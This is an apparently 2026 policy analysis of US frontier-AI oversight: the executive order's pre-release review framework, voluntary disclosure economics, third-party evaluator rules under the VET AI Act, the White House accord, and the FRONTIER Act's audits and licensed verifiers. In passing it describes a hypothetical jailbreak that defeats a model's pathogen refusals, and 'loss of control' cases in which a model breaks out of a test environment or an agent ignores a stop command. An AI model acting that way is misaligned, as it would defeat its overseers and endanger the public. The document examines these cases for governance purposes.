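President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack, and a voluntary framework for reviewing the strongest ones. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

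Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The partners are supposed to use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Because the partners get the model after the government does, the public may wait longer than 30 days.

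The order explicitly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. It calls for confidentiality and protection of intellectual property, but creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a contract or some other law.

NIST is only one of the bodies that the three departments must consult, although its testers had almost two years of experience with unreleased models. According to the CNN report, some administration officials wanted testing to go through the NSA, while others thought that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work.

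The administration finished the framework by its August deadline and kept it private. A White House official told Axios that the government wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to The Next Web. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies that attended a White House meeting accepted the arrangement, but that much of the industry still didn't know its terms. A small developer that wants to know whether its model is covered has to ask the government.

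Most of what is publicly known about the framework comes from unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. Models under review would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several offices would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release.

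The framework leaves out open models. This is odd from a safety point of view, because a developer can withdraw a closed model after a bad test but can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

Export controls imposed ten days after Trump signed the order made Anthropic withdraw Mythos and its public version, Fable. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the controls as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but in practice everyone lost access. Officials worried that users could get around the models' safeguards, according to another CNN report, carried by KQ2.

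On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. It said the government had requested this and knew who the partners were. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". RANE (2026) reported that the company complied but objected to the process becoming "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

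OpenAI had no known legal duty to limit the release, so it acted voluntarily as the bills define the term. Whether it had a real choice depends on what it expected to happen if it refused. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every frontier developer. The center is a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also calls the order a de facto licensing system and adds that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval.

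Officials gave a security reason for the controls in the Anthropic case, and the framework didn't exist yet, so the case doesn't prove that the government punishes developers for refusing to take part in reviews. But OpenAI had just watched the government take a rival's products off the market, and a short delay was minor by comparison. A company in that position might well comply even if nobody had threatened it.

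A developer could go to court instead. Just Security, a law and policy forum, argues that judges would quickly block a compulsory permit scheme that had no basis in statute. Going to court therefore offers some protection against a formal licence, but much less against an informal request backed by the possibility of export controls, which Congress has authorised. A lawsuit might also succeed only after newer models had replaced the one in dispute.

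Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that a new Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. This fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, but it is harder to check for later models because the framework is secret and the government publishes no list of its reviews. In September the White House was still insisting on reviewing new OpenAI and Anthropic models. A licensing statute would normally also set criteria and allow appeals, but no public document gives developers either.

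Pre-release review is legally voluntary, but the few American companies with the strongest closed models find it hard to refuse. The nonbinding accord that leading developers joined in September may also be less voluntary than it appears. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the accord has an end-of-December deadline for hiring outside auditors.

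The Future of AI Innovation Act wouldn't have prevented any of this. Its enforcement clause limits only NIST's director, and its disclosure clause applies only to the testbed programme. If Congress wants "voluntary" to mean that a developer can refuse safely, it would have to bar other officials from penalising a refusal, while still letting them act against a dangerous model whose developer had refused. It could be hard to tell which of the two an official was doing.

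### Whether silence gives a bad developer away

One argument is that voluntary sharing works because developers who refuse look bad. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out versions of this argument, often called "unravelling", in 1981.

Suppose four developers have models for which customers would pay 100, 80, 60 and 40 if they knew how safe each one was. Customers know the four values but not which developer has which, so they value every silent developer's model at the average for the silent group. A developer discloses its model's safety if that leaves it better off.

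| Cost of disclosure | Developers still silent | Value of silence | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 80, 60, 40 | 70 | 100 and 80 |
| 0 | 60, 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | Nobody |
| 15 | 100, 80, 60, 40 | 70 | 100, which keeps 85 |
| 15 | 80, 60, 40 | 60 | 80, which keeps 65 |
| 15 | 60, 40 | 50 | Nobody |

When disclosure is free, customers end up knowing all four values, because only the developer with the worst model stays silent and they can infer its value from that. If disclosure costs 15, the developers whose models are worth 60 and 40 both stay silent, since disclosing would leave them with 45 and 25 respectively, while silence is worth 50 to each. Customers then overvalue the worst model by 10 and undervalue the better of the two by 10.

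The second result depends on what customers initially assume about silent developers. If they assumed that any silent developer was the worst one, silence would be worth only 40, and the developer at 60 would disclose and keep 45. Both outcomes are stable when disclosure costs between 10 and 20, so suspicious customers can get more information out of developers than trusting ones can. Above 20, the developer at 60 stays silent whatever customers assume.

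The argument depends on each developer knowing how safe its own model is. Developers know more than outsiders, but CAISI and its British counterpart found flaws in OpenAI's products that the company had missed. A developer may also avoid running a test if it might not like the result. Suppose there are eight developers, two at each value, and only one of each pair has tested its model. The four untested developers have nothing to disclose. If the tested developers at 60 and 40 also stay silent, the six silent models have an average value of about 63. The tested developer at 60 therefore does better by staying silent than by disclosing its result, even though disclosure is free.

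Disclosures also have to be truthful. If customers can't check claims, a developer that scores 40 can claim 100, and the argument fails. Independent testers can help by confirming a score that a company wants to publish. But they can't stop the company from publishing only its good results unless customers know which other tests it took.

Customers need to know which developers are withholding information, but at present they often can't tell. The threshold for a covered frontier model is classified, so when a developer doesn't mention a government review, customers can't tell whether it refused one or had no model that qualified. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, says that taking part may become an industry norm. That would make refusal look worse, but only to people who know which developers have refused.

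Even when people can see that a seller has withheld information, they may not draw the right conclusion. The economist Alan Mathios studied American salad dressings before and after nutrition labels became compulsory. Beforehand, nearly all low-fat dressings had labels and most of the fattiest ones didn't, which largely fits the argument. But the fattiest dressings lost sales once labels were required, so some shoppers hadn't understood what a missing label meant. Large companies that buy AI may be more careful than those shoppers, but they also have much more complicated information to interpret.

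The most doubtful premise is that customers care about the safety in question. A bank cares whether its chatbot leaks account details, so it might pay more for a model that doesn't. It has less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help strangers make weapons, because the victims would probably be other people. If customers don't value that kind of safety, even the safest developer gains nothing by disclosing it.

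Disclosure requires staff time and secure facilities, and it carries the risk that rivals or thieves get hold of the information. The Senate bill's confidentiality clauses would reduce that risk. If they cut the total cost of disclosure from 15 to 5, the developer at 60 would gain by disclosing. But under the bill it would disclose to CAISI, and customers might see CAISI's findings only in aggregated form. The clauses would therefore also remove much of the public reward for sharing, unless the company published the results itself.

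Unlike customers, officials know which developers they have asked and which ones refused, so silence could be quite informative to them. They can also respond with export controls, and sharing becomes less voluntary as that response becomes more likely.

### Speed, trust and candour

Voluntary sharing is quick to set up. The institute began signing agreements with developers in 2024, while Congress has spent more than three years on testbed bills without enacting one. The institute and a developer can also change their agreement when a new kind of model appears.

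Voluntary sharing can also produce more useful information than a legal duty would. A developer that wants help can give testers a version of its model without safeguards, explain how its filters work and answer questions the same day. OpenAI, for example, quickly fixed the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. A company under a legal duty has more reason to let its lawyers decide what to hand over, and they may supply only what the law lists. The Congressional Research Service expects participants in the new framework to collaborate more closely with government agencies on security, but also to face more probing questions about training data and test results.

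Evidence from aviation suggests that people report problems more openly when their reports are confidential. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally won't fine a pilot for an unintentional violation reported this way. Pilots and other aviation workers have submitted more than a million reports. However, they also work under binding safety rules, and the law separately requires reports of accidents. The programme is therefore better evidence for adding voluntary reports to compulsory ones than for relying on voluntary reports alone.

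Developers' trust also depends on how the government uses its other powers. Anthropic had been sharing models with federal testers for almost two years when the Commerce Department restricted Mythos and Fable. No public evidence shows that CAISI's findings led to the controls, but a developer might now wonder whether a weakness it reports could become a reason to restrict its product.

### Selection, withdrawal and unpublished findings

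The companies that volunteer may not be typical. If only the developers with safety values of 100 and 80 submitted their models, a testing body would find an average of 90, although the average for all four developers is 70. An aggregated report could then reassure the public because the least safe developers had not submitted their models. CAISI's coverage is better than in this example, since the five companies with known agreements include the leading American ones. But they don't include Meta or Nvidia, which the Center for American Progress also lists as developers of frontier models.

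A developer can also stop sharing. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute wouldn't get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The companies may not have made this decision freely. The White House wanted an American review first "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The British institute lost access to those models, at least for a time, because another government objected. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as still unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

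The public may never see the findings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites Wall Street Journal reporting that officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports on model reviews while the administration carried out the executive order. The CNN report adds that CAISI had to stop communicating with the public and for a time couldn't attend meetings with other agencies. CAISI's later reports, described in the previous section, were about Chinese models. Customers can therefore read a detailed government assessment of GLM-5.2, a model its developer didn't submit, but no comparable report on the American models that companies have shared voluntarily since the order.

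Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) considers voluntary company reports insufficient and wants compulsory reporting of incidents, with powers to investigate serious ones. A smaller change would be for the government to publish the names of the developers it asks for access, the models they provide and the requests they refuse. This would reveal no trade secrets, and customers could see which developers had refused. The Future of AI Innovation Act doesn't require such a list, and its sponsors would need to add a sentence saying that a company can't mark its own refusal as confidential.

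## Voluntary rules for third-party evaluators

An AI developer can hire a testing company or fund a university group to test its model instead of going to the government, then tell customers that an independent body has checked the model. No federal law defines "independent" for this purpose. The U.S. Senate's VET AI Act, which Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito introduced on 31 July 2025, would have NIST write guidelines for such checks and defines who may carry them out.

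### Who counts as a third party

The ordinary definition of a third-party evaluator excludes only the developer and its affiliates. An affiliate is usually a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares its parent company. The definition therefore includes an amateur, as well as a consultancy that gets all its income from the developer.

The VET AI Act has a stricter term, "nonaffiliated third party". To qualify, an evaluator must:

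- have no common ownership or common corporate control with the developer or deployer
- be able to demonstrate financial independence from them
- employ nobody whom they also employ
- have expertise in data privacy, security and AI risk management, and know the type of system it is evaluating

A developer is anyone who builds, designs, codes, produces, trains or owns an AI system. A deployer operates one, for itself or for others. A hospital that runs another company's diagnostic model is only a deployer, but it probably becomes a developer too if it trains the model further on its own scans.

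The condition about money is the hardest to apply. Suppose two testing companies each charge the makers of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, $400,000. That fee is 2 per cent of yearly income for a company that earns $20 million, but 80 per cent for one that earns $500,000. The bill sets no limit between these, and doesn't specify who decides whether an evaluator has demonstrated its independence. The condition can hardly ban all fees, because the sponsors want evaluators to work with companies much as they do in finance, where the client pays. It probably means that an evaluator may take a fee but may not depend on it.

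A university team could pass the bill's funding test even if it relies on the developer's money. If Heron's makers give a laboratory $1 million, that might pay half its researchers but be a tiny part of the university's budget. A laboratory usually isn't a separate legal body, so the university's finances would probably count, and the team would pass. The rule on shared staff, by contrast, could exclude too many researchers. If one law professor works for the developer on Fridays, the university and the developer share an employee, and the bill, read literally, disqualifies all the university's computer scientists.

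A National Laboratory that tests Heron under a government contract should count as independent of the developer, since it shares no owner with the developer and takes no money from it. But the laboratory might not qualify as an evaluator if it also uses the model, because an organisation that operates a system for its own use is a deployer, and evaluators must be independent of deployers too. For example, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to put its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, so Los Alamos might not qualify to evaluate those models. NIST could avoid this result by counting only the deployer whose use of the system is under evaluation.

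If an investment fund owns 15 per cent of Heron's developer and all of a testing company, the testing company isn't an affiliate in the usual sense, because the fund doesn't control the developer. But the bill also excludes evaluators "related by common ownership" and sets no minimum stake, so the testing company probably doesn't qualify. Read literally, the bill would also exclude a testing company if a pension fund owned 0.1 per cent of both it and the developer, which can't be what the sponsors want.

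In 2025, for example, Meta bought a 49 per cent non-voting stake in Scale, the company that wrote the DualChem chemistry benchmark. Scale should fail to qualify as an evaluator of Meta's models, even though Meta has no vote. It could still qualify to evaluate OpenAI's models, because the bill has no rule about evaluators whose part-owners compete with the developer.

The bill also has no rule against evaluators checking their own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps a developer design its safety controls and later issues a favourable report on them. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the example is fair, since such a firm could meet all four of the bill's conditions.

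The rules also require only rather narrow expertise. A privacy consultancy that has never tried to break a model's safeguards could qualify to test them if it knows something about that type of model.

### The guidelines, the committee and the study

The bill would give NIST a year from enactment to write voluntary guidelines for external assurance, which is evaluation by a nonaffiliated third party, and internal assurance, which is evaluation by the company's own staff. Internal evaluators need a reporting structure that encourages impartiality, for example one where they report to the board instead of to an executive whose bonus depends on the launch. Both kinds of evaluation would verify claims about how a system works and look for serious errors and vulnerabilities.

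External assurance must also follow NIST's guidelines or other consensus standards. A researcher who breaks a model with a technique that no standard covers would therefore fall outside the definition. This wouldn't be illegal, but a developer could dismiss the finding because the method wasn't recognised, even though new attacks are often the ones developers most need to hear about.

NIST would have to identify standards on five subjects:

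- consumer privacy
- ways to assess and reduce harm to individuals
- the quality of datasets
- documentation and disclosure to outsiders
- governance and process controls

These subjects suit a program that screens job applicants or sets credit limits. The list omits hacking, weapons and models that escape from test environments, three topics that have dominated the debate in 2026. NIST could still cover them, because external assurance includes looking for any "substantial vulnerability" or "negative societal impact".

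The guidelines would also recommend how often and how widely to evaluate a system, and what minimum information and technical resources the evaluator should get. This advice on access may be the most useful part, because an evaluator who can only use a public chat window learns much less than one who has a version of the model without safeguards. If NIST published a minimum, customers could at least see when a developer had offered less.

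NIST would have to publish draft guidelines, accept comments for at least 30 days and review the guidelines at least every two years. It could not require any specific product or solution.

The commerce secretary would appoint an advisory committee of up to 20 people within 90 days of publication to study who should be allowed to do this work. At least one member must come from each of 12 kinds of organisation, including developers, evaluators, consumer groups, civil rights groups, labour organisations and accreditation bodies. The secretary could fill the other eight seats freely, and the bill doesn't limit how many go to developers. The committee would study how other fields license, certify or accredit independent checkers. It would then have a year to recommend qualifications and independence rules for AI evaluators, and to advise whether existing accreditation schemes could be combined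 to cover them.

The secretary would separately study whether there are enough capable evaluators. The study would cover their staff, tools, methods and computers, how they protect developers' secrets, and the demand for their services. It would also examine whether laboratories that NIST already accredits for other work could evaluate AI systems.

If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the guidelines would be due by 1 March 2028, and the committee's recommendations and the study would be due by about the end of May 2029. Evaluators would therefore have guidelines for their work for more than a year before receiving official advice on who is fit to do it. The secretary would have to consider the recommendations but would not have to adopt them.

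### What changed after 2024

The 2024 U.S. Senate text addressed evaluators' qualifications sooner. It directed NIST to recommend, in the guidelines themselves, the expertise, professional licensing and accountability that an evaluator should have. An evaluator had to be qualified "as determined by" those guidelines to count as a nonaffiliated third party. The 2025 text drops both provisions and leaves qualifications to the committee. This avoids duplicate work, since the 2024 committee would have made similar recommendations a year later, but it also removes the only official document that would have set a standard for evaluators.

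The 2025 bill also makes smaller changes. The 2024 version's committee had at most 15 members from 11 kinds of organisation, and the new bill adds a seat for non-profit professional bodies in assurance. That description fits the Institute of Internal Auditors, which said in 2024 that it had supplied language for the bill. The 2025 bill also requires NIST to review the guidelines every two years instead of "periodically". Internal evaluators no longer have to look for negative effects on society, although external ones still do. This makes some sense, because a company's own staff are badly placed to judge whether its product harms the public, but they may also be the only people who see the evidence.

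### The comparison with financial auditors

Senator John Hickenlooper called for AI auditing standards in a February 2024 speech, as part of a plan called "Trust, but Verify", according to his office. Senator Shelley Moore Capito's office describes the bill's evaluators as neutral third parties with a function similar to those in the financial industry. Investors want an outsider to check a company's accounts because the company has an interest in reporting high profits, and an AI company has a similar interest in reporting that its model is safe.

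The analogy supports the need for a check, but financial auditors work within a legal system that the bill wouldn't create for AI. American companies that sell shares to the public must have their accounts audited by auditors registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their work and can punish them. Other countries also supervise auditors. In July, Australia's securities regulator reminded registered company auditors of their legal and ethical duties (Umesh, *Australia's ASIC reiterates regulatory obligations for company auditors*, 2026). In December, Britain's audit regulator published two papers on how audit firms should manage the quality of their work (Umesh, *FRC issues guidance on audit quality management systems*, 2026).

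Congress created the American oversight board in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for other services. The 2002 law banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The VET AI Act has no such ban, so evaluators could sell consulting to the companies they evaluate, much as auditors could before the 2002 law.

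Financial auditors have an easier job than AI evaluators in one respect, because they can ask a bank to confirm how much money a client has. Nobody holds a reliable record of everything a model can do, so an AI evaluator has to find out by experiment, which raises problems of sampling and validity.

### Accreditation

Accreditation is formal recognition that an evaluator is competent to do a specified kind of work. It differs from certification, which usually applies to the product or company being evaluated. For example, a laboratory might be accredited to test bicycle helmets, and a helmet that passes gets a certificate.

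NIST accredits laboratories through its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program. A laboratory applies for particular test methods, because being good at one kind of testing, such as carpet testing, doesn't prove it can do another, such as encryption testing. Assessors then visit to inspect the equipment and records, interview staff and watch them work, and the laboratory has to correct any faults they find. The main international standard, ISO/IEC 17025, requires laboratories to be impartial and to estimate the uncertainty of their results. Laboratories in the program renew their accreditation every year, and assessors come back regularly.

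Laboratories usually also take proficiency tests, in which several of them test the same thing and compare results. AI evaluators could do the same. Suppose five evaluators each run the same copy of a model 1,000 times on the file-stealing task from the first section. If the model's true success rate is 30 per cent, chance should move most results by no more than about three points. Four evaluators report between 28 and 32 per cent, but the fifth reports 60 per cent because it gave the model twice as long. The accreditation body would then know which evaluator to investigate. With only 50 runs each, chance variation would hide all but the largest mistakes.

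Even a competent tester might currently struggle with such an exercise, as the unexplained difference between CAISI's two ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 suggests. An accreditation body would want an explanation before deciding whether either result was wrong.

AI evaluation lacks several things that accreditation needs. NIST's guide to automated benchmark tests is still a draft, so assessors have no settled procedure to hold evaluators to. Evaluators also have no model with a known level of danger to check their tests against, whereas a laboratory can check its scales with a weight of known mass. Few people know enough about frontier models to assess the evaluators, and many of them work for developers or the evaluators themselves. By the time assessors return for their next review, the tests they approved may be too easy for the latest models.

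Certifiers can be accredited to audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. Their certificates show that a company has processes for handling risk, but not whether its model can help someone make a weapon. Desai reports that a newer scheme from the American accountants' institute, AICPA, and a company called AIUC combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

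The best approach for now may be to accredit evaluators for lasting skills, such as keeping records, securing model weights and reporting margins of error, and to add specific tests to the requirements as those tests mature. This would exclude careless evaluators while letting good ones improve their methods.

### The White House accord

The companies with the most powerful models are already choosing auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted it (Stan, *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, 2026). The document has fewer than 400 words and makes four substantive points (New Vision, *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*, 2026).

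Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the commitments, under which each company will monitor its models during training and after release for dangerous abilities and attempts to break into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess the same controls, and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports.

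On 3 December the companies and the White House task force on superintelligence agreed on deadlines, which are listed in Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The board committee's deadline is the least firm, because the White House says only that the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

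A company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs standards for the auditor to check. That could be useful if the auditor points out gaps while the company is still writing the standards. But if the auditor helps write them, it will later be checking its own work.

The accord also requires auditors to check only whether controls are "operating as intended". Suppose a company intends its staff to review every alarm within seven days, and the auditor finds that they always do. The control would pass, even if a model could break into another company's network in an hour. The auditor could mention this, but the accord doesn't require it to judge whether the intended controls are good enough.

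Desai's main criticism is that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by hiring a team of experienced hackers for six months or by hiring an accounting firm to read its policies for a week. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish and no penalty for a company that never hires one. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to CP24's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

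Guidelines of the VET kind would fill some of these gaps.

| Left open by the accord | What the VET AI Act would provide | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | A definition, then a committee's recommendations | Anyone to check the evaluators |
| Conflicts of interest | Conditions on ownership, money and shared staff | A limit on fees and a rule against checking one's own work |
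| Scope | Advice on scope and minimum access | A duty to follow the advice |
| Completion date | Advice on how often to evaluate | A deadline |
| Publication | Guidance on how companies may disclose results | A duty to publish |
| Penalties | Nothing | Any penalty |

NIST's guidelines would also come late. LegiScan's *US SB2615* (2025) lists the bill as still in the Senate Commerce Committee at the last recorded update, and the bill will lapse on 3 January unless Congress enacts it first. Even if the next Congress passed it quickly, the companies' auditors would have been working for more than a year before the guidelines were due.

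Without waiting for the bill to become law, the companies could put its four conditions into their contracts this month, add a rule against auditors reviewing their own designs, and publish each audit's scope. NIST could start too, because it already has a statutory duty to support guidelines for trustworthy AI.

### Only the willing

Voluntary rules bind only companies that accept them. Capito presented this as an advantage, saying that the guidelines would help the systems "that choose to adopt them". As with voluntary sharing, the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to take part. Stan reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting in September but didn't sign the accord. They may have good reasons, but nobody can make them explain. The accord may not have changed the signatories' behaviour much either. CP24 notes that the companies were already taking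 some of the steps or had promised to.

The case for starting with voluntary rules is that a law requiring evaluations needs standards to refer to, and writing them takes years. If Congress ordered every frontier developer to hire a qualified evaluator next month, nobody could say who was qualified. Voluntary guidelines would let NIST find out which rules work while mistakes still do little harm. The accord allows for a later law, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

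Voting machines provide some evidence that voluntary rules can make it easier to introduce compulsory ones later. Under a 2002 law, NIST assesses laboratories, and a federal commission accredits them to test voting machines against guidelines that are voluntary at the national level. Many states then made some part of that testing compulsory. They could do this quickly because the guidelines and laboratories already existed. The change took longer in financial auditing. The Federal Reserve published voluntary guidance on auditing company accounts in 1917, but Congress didn't require audited accounts for new public share offerings until 1933, after a stock market crash had ruined many investors.

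The voluntary stage can also become an excuse for delay. The bill's supporters in 2024 had different hopes for it. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for safety rules, wanted a way to tell whether companies' own evaluations were honest and complete. The technology trade group CCIA praised "flexible regulation" and voluntary standards. A company could support the guidelines for years because they made a law seem less urgent, and its staff could help write them so that the company already met them.

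Even so, the bill is worth passing if the alternative is no standard at all. It would be a better basis for later mandatory rules if its sponsors restored the 2024 clause on qualifications. Congress could then require developers to use evaluators who meet NIST's published criteria, instead of starting with a committee report that the commerce secretary was free to ignore.

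## Assessments required by law

A law that requires AI developers to undergo an outside assessment must also specify what the assessor checks. The two main options are a compliance audit, which checks whether a developer followed its own published safety framework, and an adequacy assessment, which judges whether following that framework would reduce the risk enough.

### Passing one check and failing the other

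Suppose the makers of an imaginary model, Heron, publish a framework that requires staff to ask the model 500 questions whose answers could help someone make a pathogen before each release. The model must refuse at least 98 per cent of the questions, and a vice-president must sign the results. Heron refuses 99 per cent, and the vice-president signs. An auditor reads the logs, repeats some of the questions and reports full compliance.

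Another team then assesses whether the framework is adequate. The staff had asked every question openly, so this team puts 300 of the questions to Heron again, using a jailbreak that anyone can find online, and Heron answers 180 of them. The developer kept every promise in its framework, but the framework gives little protection against someone who spends ten minutes looking for a way around the safeguards.

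Conversely, if the safeguards were excellent but the vice-president signed a week late, the auditor would have to record a breach, even though the delay made nobody less safe.

A compliance audit is easier than an adequacy assessment because the auditor mostly compares records with a framework that the developer wrote. A developer that promises little is unlikely to break its promises, so a law that requires only compliance audits rewards vague frameworks unless it also sets minimum contents for them. An adequacy assessment avoids this problem, but it requires people who can attack models and someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. The White House accord calls for something much closer to a compliance audit.

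### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, would require both checks. It sorts developers into three tiers, and those in higher tiers also have the duties of the tiers below. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office gives the computing threshold. The money thresholds cover the previous 36 months.

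| Tier | Threshold | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report with each new model; report on critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published safety framework; yearly compliance audit; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
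| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing adequacy assessment by a licensed body |

A developer must exceed both money thresholds to enter a higher tier. A company that had spent $20 billion on a model but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, where neither a framework nor an audit is required. If it used the model only internally, it wouldn't have to produce a transparency report either, because that duty begins when outsiders get access.

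The bill counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, but it defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition leaves out a parent company that owns an AI laboratory directly. A laboratory with $30 million in revenue could avoid the audit even if its parent earned $100 billion. The sponsors could fix this by adding the word "directly".

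A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would run the system and could raise the thresholds, but not lower them. The bill requires the official to consider improvements in training efficiency, although those are a reason to lower the computing threshold.

The definition of a critical safety incident may cause trouble for incident reporting. It includes theft of a model's weights, serious harm and "loss of control", but the bill doesn't define the last term. A model that breaks out of a test environment and attacks another company would surely count, but it's less clear whether an agent that ignores a stop command for two minutes would. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites cybersecurity as a warning, because Congress required reports of serious incidents in 2022 and nobody had settled on a definition four years later.

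### The yearly audit

Every large developer would have to hire a third party each year to check compliance with its own framework. The auditor needs demonstrated competence, including experience with people who understand the safety of frontier models, but doesn't need a licence. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, though the developer may pay a fee that doesn't depend on the findings.

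The auditor may have access to all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of anything the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read all material on the developer's premises, without taking notes or making copies. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to defend a critical finding six months later.

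The report must describe any material departure from the framework and assess the company's internal controls. It must also name the people who did the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

A developer that is already large when the bill becomes law has one year to publish its framework and hire an auditor. If it does both on the last day, the auditor starts work with no record of compliance to examine.

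### Licensed verifiers for the largest developers

Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the under secretary. Applicants submit a plan covering their benchmarks and metrics, how they will keep them current, how they will recommend repairs and check them, and who will do the work. To grant a licence, the under secretary must find every element of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry as a whole. Under the VET AI Act, an evaluator need only be independent of the developer or deployer of the system it evaluates.

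An IVO can give part of an assessment to a specialist, such as a biology laboratory, but remains responsible for the result. The developer must promptly give the IVO access to unredacted records, staff, systems and other information it reasonably needs. The developer may set security rules, but only ones "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If a restriction materially limits the work, the IVO must describe the restriction in its report. An IVO would therefore be in a stronger position than the yearly auditor, though the bill does not bar one firm from doing both jobs.

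The IVO reports at least every six months, to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. The process then has three steps:

1. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about each recommendation.
2. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are enough.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the key findings and the IVO's opinion to the under secretary, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

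The under secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example to see whether someone else gets the same result. If an IVO learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report the change within seven days.

The duty to hire an IVO starts a year after the under secretary first licenses one that can take on a client. If Congress enacted the bill on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August. If the first such licence followed on 1 December, existing very large developers would have until 1 December 2028 to hire an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until June 2029, more than two years after enactment. The bill sets no deadline for granting the first licence, so an under secretary who disliked the system could keep the duty from ever starting by rejecting every applicant.

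### How much risk the bill accepts

An IVO judges whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include help with weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping the control of its developer or a user.

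Suppose Heron would bring $30 billion in benefits next year and has a 1 per cent chance of contributing to an attack that does $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is 0.01 × $1 trillion, or $10 billion. Heron passes because the definition requires only that the benefits be larger than the expected damage. It would pass even if its makers had left out a $5 million safeguard that would halve the risk. They would then fail under the many safety laws that require a company to take every reasonable precaution.

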